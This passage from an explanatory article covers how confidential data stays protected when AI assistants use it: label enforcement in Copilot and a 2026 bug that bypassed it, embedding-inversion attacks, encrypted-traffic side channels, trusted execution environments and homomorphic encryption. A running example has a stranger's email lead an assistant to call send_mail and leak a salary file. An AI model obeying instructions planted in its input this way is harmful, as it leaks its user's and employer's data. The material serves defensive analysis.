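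Ana doesn't have the EXTRACT right, but her device still has to decrypt the document for her to view it, so software has to prevent copying. Microsoft lists cases where that protection doesn't apply. In the Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted content from the open tab without EXTRACT, unless the company has a separate data-loss rule for Edge. Copilot Chat can also return some content when the encryption was added separately from the label, and it doesn't recognise labels on data from outside connectors.

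A shared assistant can also show people data they don't have permission to see. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, checks the rights of the person asking but not those of everyone who can read the answer. If Ana asks it about a payroll file in the channel's storage, Ben might see the summary even if he can't open the file. Microsoft warns the asker about this risk, and administrators can turn the agent off.

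Settings also affect which encrypted files Copilot can use. Microsoft says that if a company hasn't enabled labels for SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage services, Copilot can use encrypted files only when they are open in Office apps on Windows. Microsoft recommends enabling the labels, which helps the company manage its files but may also let Copilot read more of them.

### When Copilot ignored the labels

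In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that companies had labelled confidential, even though they had set data-loss prevention rules to keep Copilot from processing them. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces the failure to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

Customers reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft's advisory, CW1226324, is dated 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. Willing (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that Microsoft confirmed the failure. According to TechInformed, public copies of the incident record don't specify when the fault began or how many companies and emails it affected.

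After the fix reached its own account, Office 365 IT Pros sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents, which shows the rule working in one simple case. Office 365 IT Pros also questions Microsoft's testing, since Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential mail.

CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that Microsoft called the error a "non-issue". The emails were in the user's own folders, so Copilot was normally summarising them for someone who could already read them. But a company may exclude such emails to keep their text out of a model's input, where a stranger's planted instructions could direct the model to use it. If Ana had emailed the salary file to the accountant, Copilot might have been able to read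 the copy in her Sent Items folder despite its label.

A label works only if software that can read the text enforces it. If a fault makes the software skip the label, the text is still readable, but software without the key would get only encrypted data even with the same fault. A faulty key service might release a key to the wrong program, but then two separate systems have to fail before the text reaches the model. For files that the assistant should never read, Ana's employer should withhold the key rather than rely on a label alone.

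Microsoft has continued to add label-based controls. Collab365 Spaces' *Purview labels can now block Copilot file analysis* describes one planned for general release in June 2026. The control gives companies another way to exclude files, but it works only if Copilot's software enforces it.

### Recovering text from search vectors

Encrypting the original documents doesn't protect every copy of what they contain. The assistant's search index also holds a vector for each passage, which the search software ordinarily has to read. Someone who copies the vectors from a running system may be able to reconstruct the text. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a method called vec2text:

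1. The attacker obtains a vector and has access to the *embedding model* that produced it, meaning the model that converts text to vectors.
2. A second model, trained on pairs of texts and vectors, guesses the text.
3. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model and compares the new vector with the stolen one.
4. A third model uses the guess and the difference between the vectors to write a better guess.
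5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the guesses stop improving.

The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with the original models and recovered 94%. With a different embedding model and passages of about 81 tokens, the exact rate was 8.1%, but most individual words were still recovered, with a token-overlap score of 84 out of 100. An attacker might therefore learn what a longer passage is about without getting every word right.

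The attack also depends on training with passages of the right length. A version trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly. It still recovered 36% of real leaked passwords rated easy, 22% of those rated medium and 4% of those rated hard.

Newer commercial embedding models are vulnerable too. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 in each category. The table shows how many the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

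| Embedding model | Health-related requests | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (older, open) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health questions may have been easier because many follow stock patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of...". They weren't medical records, and the test didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, so it can't show how often an attacker would recover an actual salary. It also used at most five rounds of correction, while the 94% result used 50 and a wider search, so a more determined attacker might do better. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which many criminals could afford.

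*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs no training and only requires the attacker to be able to send texts to the embedding model. All the reconstruction attacks the paper reviews require either that access or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. A company could therefore make these attacks harder by running a private embedding model, but a few leaked pairs might undo that advantage.

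Changing the stored vectors can also make the original text harder to recover. Seputis and colleagues found that adding a small amount of random noise reduced how much text could be recovered, but too much noise makes search worse. Rounding each number to 8 bits was simpler. On one collection, it cut the overlap between recovered and original text from 59.1 to 19.0 out of 100, while search quality stayed the same. On another, the overlap fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. The attacking models hadn't been trained on rounded vectors, so an attacker who trained a model on them might recover more.

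Some fixes don't work at all. One proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number *c*. But as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out, an attacker can remove this number by dividing each vector by its length. For any vector *e* and positive *c*,

*ce* / ‖*ce*‖ = *e* / ‖*e*‖

Morris and colleagues conclude that companies should protect vectors as carefully as the original text. Ana's employer should encrypt the index, restrict who can copy it, and delete a passage's vector when it deletes the passage. It should also leave client-side encrypted files out of the index, because a readable vector would reveal part of the encrypted content.

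### Inferring topics from encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper can learn something from an encrypted conversation without recovering any text. TLS hides the content of a message but not its approximate size. Ignoring compression,

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Many assistants *stream* their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. A long word then makes a larger message than a short one, and the gaps between messages show how quickly the model generates tokens. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns could reveal the topic of a question to an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

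The researchers chose a target topic, whether money laundering is legal, and wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the target topic from message sizes and timing. The final test used 20 versions that weren't in the training data.

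The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier finds most of the target conversations with few false alarms. The best classifier for each model scored from 71.2% for Amazon's Nova Lite to 100.0% for Mistral Large. Sizes alone were usually enough to identify the target conversations. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time, was harder to classify, with a score of 83.5%.

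McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an eavesdropper could detect a target topic if only one conversation in 10,001 was about it. For 17 of the 28 models, the eavesdropper could catch 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. However, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.026%, even though none occurred among the 11,716 unrelated questions. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce 2.6 false alarms for every 0.2 correct detections, so only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be about the topic. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that real traffic could give different results.

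They tested three fixes on versions of GPT-4o mini, chosen partly because it was hard to protect:

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Add fake messages at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models tested. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or didn't respond. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) explains that OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to a field called "obfuscation", and that Mistral uses a similar field called "p".

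After the fix, Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk to its own service. The attack still scored 92.9%, but a score that high can come with many false alarms when the topic is rare. In the main test, a model with a score of 93.4% had an estimated precision of 2.3% when the eavesdropper tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations. Better classifiers could change Microsoft's assessment, and the classifiers in the study improved with more data.

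Encrypted traffic may reveal more about an agent's work than about a chat, because agents make many calls in a recognisable order. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded groups of agents working on ten types of task, such as fixing bugs and analysing contracts. A classifier identified the type of task from the agents' encrypted traffic to the model about 85% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. With traffic from only one agent, it was right 66.5% to 78.0% of the time, depending on how the group was organised.

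Hiding message sizes wouldn't have been enough, because the classifier still identified 54.0% to 58.7% of tasks from the timing and order of messages alone. But the eavesdropper had labelled examples of every possible task, which a real one might not have. The models also ran on the researchers' own computers, so these results don't show how well the commercial providers' fixes work.

Research on website traffic found the same weakness. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) cites a review of nine defences, most of which failed against newer attacks. Hiding sizes left timing exposed, while adding random delays did not hide sizes. Sending data at a fixed rate can in theory remove the differences, but one such design more than doubled the amount of traffic.

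An eavesdropper could probably learn that Ana is working on payroll, but not what anyone earns. Microsoft advises concerned users to use a VPN (an encrypted link that hides traffic from the local network), avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, or turn streaming off. Without streaming, Ana must wait for the full answer, and an eavesdropper can still see roughly how long the answer is and how long it took.

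## Encryption while the model is processing data

The company that hosts the model usually has to decrypt Ana's prompt before the model can use it. Anyone who controls the machine can then read the prompt, the stranger's email and any salary figures the assistant has retrieved.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 description of its own AI service, explains why a provider's promise not to look at users' data is hard to check. A software update might start logging prompts by mistake without any outsider noticing. The user's device usually can't confirm which software the server is running. Administrators who repair a failing server often have full access to it, and so does a criminal who steals an administrator's account.

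There are two main ways to keep the provider from reading data while the model processes it. The model can work on readable text inside hardware designed to keep the provider from seeing it, or it can compute on text that stays encrypted throughout.

### How a device checks a server before sending a prompt

The hardware approach uses a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an isolated area whose memory is meant to be unreadable to the machine's operator. The processor encrypts that memory, so an administrator who copies it gets unreadable data. But Ana's device still has to check whether a remote server has a TEE and what is running inside it.

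The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, defines *remote attestation* as a way for users to verify that their software is running unmodified in a genuine TEE. As evidence, the hardware produces a report containing a *measurement*, a hash of the software. Changing a single line of code changes the measurement.

In Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a request works roughly like this:

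1. Apple publishes the measurement of each software release in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection.
2. A server starts up. Its hardware runs only code that Apple has signed, and it holds a private key that nobody is supposed to be able to copy.
3. Ana's phone asks for a server. A load balancer, which can't read her prompt, offers a small group of them.
4. The phone checks the certificate for each server's hardware and looks up each measurement in the public log.
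5. The phone encrypts the prompt with a new key. It then encrypts that key separately for each server that passed the check.
6. One of these servers decrypts the key and the prompt, runs the model and returns the answer. It then deletes Ana's data.

If *p* is the prompt, *k* the new key, and *L* the set of measurements in the log, the phone sends

*C* = Enc(*k*, *p*) and *W*ⱼ = Enc(*K*ⱼ, *k*), for each server *j* with *m*ⱼ in *L*

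where *K*ⱼ is the server's public key and *m*ⱼ its measurement. A server with altered software has a measurement that isn't in the log, so it never receives a copy of *k* that it can decrypt.

Apple also left out remote login and general-purpose logging, which administrators would normally use. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily steer a particular person's requests to it. If there were 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 20 of them, one compromised server could decrypt about 0.2% of requests.

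Attestation establishes which software is running, but that software may still have bugs. Apple therefore publishes its releases so that outsiders can inspect them, and SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* describes the virtual research lab Apple built for this. But Apple allows up to 90 days between adding a release to the log and publishing it, and in that time a phone may send prompts to software that nobody outside the company has examined.

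In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says this is for its most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use by agents. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only releases it has approved. Some protections weren't in place at first, and Apple planned to add them during a summer preview.

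### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, uses an AMD-based TEE to isolate memory from the host machine. The language models run on Google's own chips, TPUs, which Google claims offer protection "comparable to a typical TEE". A request may pass through several machines, so they check one another's attestation before exchanging data. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service runs on a single set of Google technology. A user therefore depends on one company for most of the chips, the data centres and the software, whereas Apple's newer arrangement divides these among several companies.

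WhatsApp's Private Processing handles requests such as summarising messages. According to Meta (2025), the phone compares the server's measurements with a ledger kept by a third party, then encrypts the request with a temporary key that Meta and WhatsApp can't access.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an outside review of this system as it stood in August 2025, lists 28 issues, eight of them rated high. One of the eight was that attestation did not guarantee that a report was new, a property called *freshness*. Without that guarantee, an attacker might be able to reuse a genuine earlier report, even if the server is no longer in the state it describes. The phone could check that a report is new by sending a one-time number, like the one in a signed permission, for the hardware to sign along with the measurement.

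### What confidential GPUs cost

Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to cover both the GPUs and the main processor. The slowdown can be small. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4% to 8% lower throughput on NVIDIA's H100, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200, where all input and output requires extra copying between protected and unprotected memory.

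In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on one B200 machine with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on reduced throughput by only 1% to 3% when they configured the system well, but by 30% to 40% with standard inference software.

They trace part of the loss to a fixed delay each time the main processor starts an operation on the GPU, which matters less when the server handles many requests together. The rest comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs and depends on how much data they exchange. The GPU's computing speed, memory capacity and energy use don't change. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, so tests by a group without a commercial interest would be useful, but the earlier results from ETH Zurich also suggest that speed is rarely a good reason to do without a TEE.

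### Physical attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the TEEs in current server processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack uses a device that costs under $1,000 to build and records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* was disclosed weeks after two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap.

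The recorded traffic is encrypted, but SC Media explains that Intel's and AMD's chips encrypt deterministically, so the same data written to the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers used the information revealed by these repetitions to extract secret keys from both companies' TEEs, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestation reports.

A stolen attestation key can do more harm than a single stolen prompt, because the attacker can use it to sign a report for a machine that has no protection. Ana's device would find an approved measurement in the report and release her prompt's key to a machine the attacker can read. The researchers also showed that stolen keys could defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection in this way without breaking the GPU itself.

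The attack requires physical access to a server, according to SecurityWeek. The stranger who emailed Ana and most other criminals wouldn't have that access, but a data-centre employee could, as could a provider that decides to spy on its customers. TEEs are meant to protect against the provider. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Both companies treat physical attacks as outside what these products are designed to resist.

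Operators therefore have to add their own protections. Apple keeps a ledger of every Google Cloud machine that belongs to PCC, so an attestation report from an unknown machine shouldn't be enough to establish trust. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation based on at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker with a stolen Intel key would still need to defeat the other manufacturer's check. This should make the attack much harder, but Apple's announcement doesn't report testing the arrangement against TEE.fail.

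### The dispute over private messages

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, which is supposed to mean that only the people in a conversation can read it. Suppose Ana and Ben are in a WhatsApp group, and Ana asks for a summary of 80 unread messages. Her phone sends them to a trusted execution environment (TEE) in Meta's infrastructure, where a model reads them. People disagree about whether this is consistent with end-to-end encryption.

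Meta argues that nobody new can read the messages. Only Ana's phone and the selected TEEs can decrypt the request. PPC Land quotes the goal stated in Meta's white paper, that sharing messages with the system "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else". Ana was also entitled to read the messages and could have shown them to a friend. Without this feature, she might paste the conversation into an ordinary assistant whose provider can read it.

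One argument against calling this end-to-end encryption is that the ends are supposed to be the participants' phones. Once Ana asks for a summary, a computer that belongs to none of the participants also has the readable text. Apple makes a similar distinction for its own service. It says "complete end-to-end encryption is not an option" because the model needs access to the request, and it claims end-to-end encryption only between the user's device and the approved servers.

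When WhatsApp only passes on encrypted messages, a mistake on its servers can't reveal their text, because the servers don't have the key. With Private Processing, secrecy also depends on the chips, the attestation software and the physical security of the building. Findings from Trail of Bits and TEE.fail show that these can fail. Ben may also not know that Ana's request sent his messages to a server.

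Much of the disagreement is about whether WhatsApp promised only that Meta's staff can't read messages, or that no computer except the participants' own ever has the readable text. Private Processing is compatible with the first promise if the TEE works as designed, but it breaks the second however well the TEE works. Users have good reason to understand "only the participants can read it" in the stricter sense. A messaging company should therefore present AI features as an exception and let any participant turn them off for the whole conversation.

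### Computing on text that stays encrypted

*Homomorphic encryption* could keep the stricter promise, because the server never has the readable text. The server performs calculations on encrypted numbers, and only the user's device can decrypt the result. For two numbers *a* and *b*,

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊕ Enc(*b*)) ≈ *a* + *b*

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊗ Enc(*b*)) ≈ *a* × *b*

where ⊕ and ⊗ are operations that the server can carry out without the key. Ana's device could encrypt salaries of $50,000 and $60,000, and the server could add them without learning either figure or the total. The results are approximate because most of this work on language models uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic.

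A language model mostly adds and multiplies, but it also needs operations such as division and exponentials. CKKS can't do these directly, so the server replaces them with polynomials or repeated approximations. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* that approximating an operation over a wider range of inputs requires a more complicated polynomial. A few unusually large values inside the model can therefore slow the whole calculation.

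An encrypted number also supports only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it, a slow step called *bootstrapping*. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that refreshes after at most 13 multiplications. Each refresh takes about 0.37 seconds on an H100. Producing one token with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, takes 544 seconds, of which roughly 395 are spent on 1,072 refreshes.

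To write a whole answer, the server has to use each token it chooses as input for the next one without learning which token it chose. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the server computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. It then multiplies this list by the model's table of token vectors to get the chosen token's vector, still encrypted. Ana's device can stay offline until the answer is finished. In the earlier systems they compare theirs with, the device has to decrypt the result and choose the token at every step.

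### How slow encrypted inference is

Recent papers measure different parts of the work:

| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) | Process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| *TurboFHE* | Same | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Same | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) | Produce one token with Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 5.2 minutes |
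| Kanpak and Unat | Produce one token with GPT-2 small | One H100 | 9.1 minutes |

For comparison, ordinary inference for a single user has to read all of the model's weights from memory for each token. At two bytes per weight, Llama-3-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes. An A100 can read 2.04 terabytes a second, so the minimum time per token is about

16 / 2,040 ≈ 0.008 seconds

In practice, *ROSETTA* takes about 40,000 times as long as this minimum. A 100-token reply to Ben from Llama-3-8B would take over eight and a half hours, and the models behind leading assistants are much larger. Accuracy is a lesser problem, since encryption raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity by only 1.6% on average in *ROSETTA*'s tests.

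The exact times are less certain than the table suggests. *ROSETTA*'s figure is a sum of separately measured parts, and the same method gives only 1.3 minutes per token for a GPT-2 model the same size as Kanpak and Unat's. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) reported less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B in *Cachemir*, but when the *ROSETTA* team rebuilt that system with their own settings, it took 8.2 minutes. The teams share several members, so the gap is more likely due to differences in hardware and settings than to a test meant to make *Cachemir* look slow. But even at 100 seconds per token, Ana's reply would take nearly three hours.

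Homomorphic encryption also doesn't show that the server did the right calculation. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the rules but may try to learn about the data. A dishonest server could run a different model or alter the result, even though it couldn't read the prompt. Encryption also makes safety checks harder, because a provider that can't read prompts can't screen them in the usual way. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes a filter that runs on encrypted data to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules.

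### The stranger's email inside a protected environment

Suppose Ana's employer moves her assistant into an attested TEE. Her device checks the server's report, confirms that the server is running the approved software, and releases the key. The model then reads her mail, including the stranger's request for the salary file.

Attestation isn't designed to detect this. The measurement covers the software, and in some systems attestation can also cover the instructions given to the model. NCC Group (2025) examined proofs for both in its review of WhatsApp's system. A proof of the instructions can establish that the assistant has the right system prompt, but it can't ensure that the model will follow it. The stranger's email arrives later as ordinary data. If the model obeys it and calls `send_mail`, the mail service will send the file in readable form to someone outside the company. The TEE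 hides the salaries from the provider and protects the model's processing from interference, even when the model is carrying out the attack.

With homomorphic encryption, the model would produce the harmful tool call in encrypted form. Ana's device would have to decrypt the call before any ordinary mail service could act on it, so software on the device could check the recipient before sending anything. Without that check, the device would send the file.

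A TEE can also make an attack harder to investigate, because a system such as PCC is designed to keep no record of what the model reads and writes. So Ana's employer should record tool calls at the mail service and document store, which have to read the requests anyway.

Attestation can still support permissions if the software that checks tool calls runs inside the same environment. The measurement then includes that software's code, so the mail service can refuse the assistant's requests if someone has removed or changed the checks. But the employer must first write a rule limiting where confidential files can be sent. If the approved software lets Ana's assistant send them to any address, the stranger will still get the salary file, even though the attestation report is correct.
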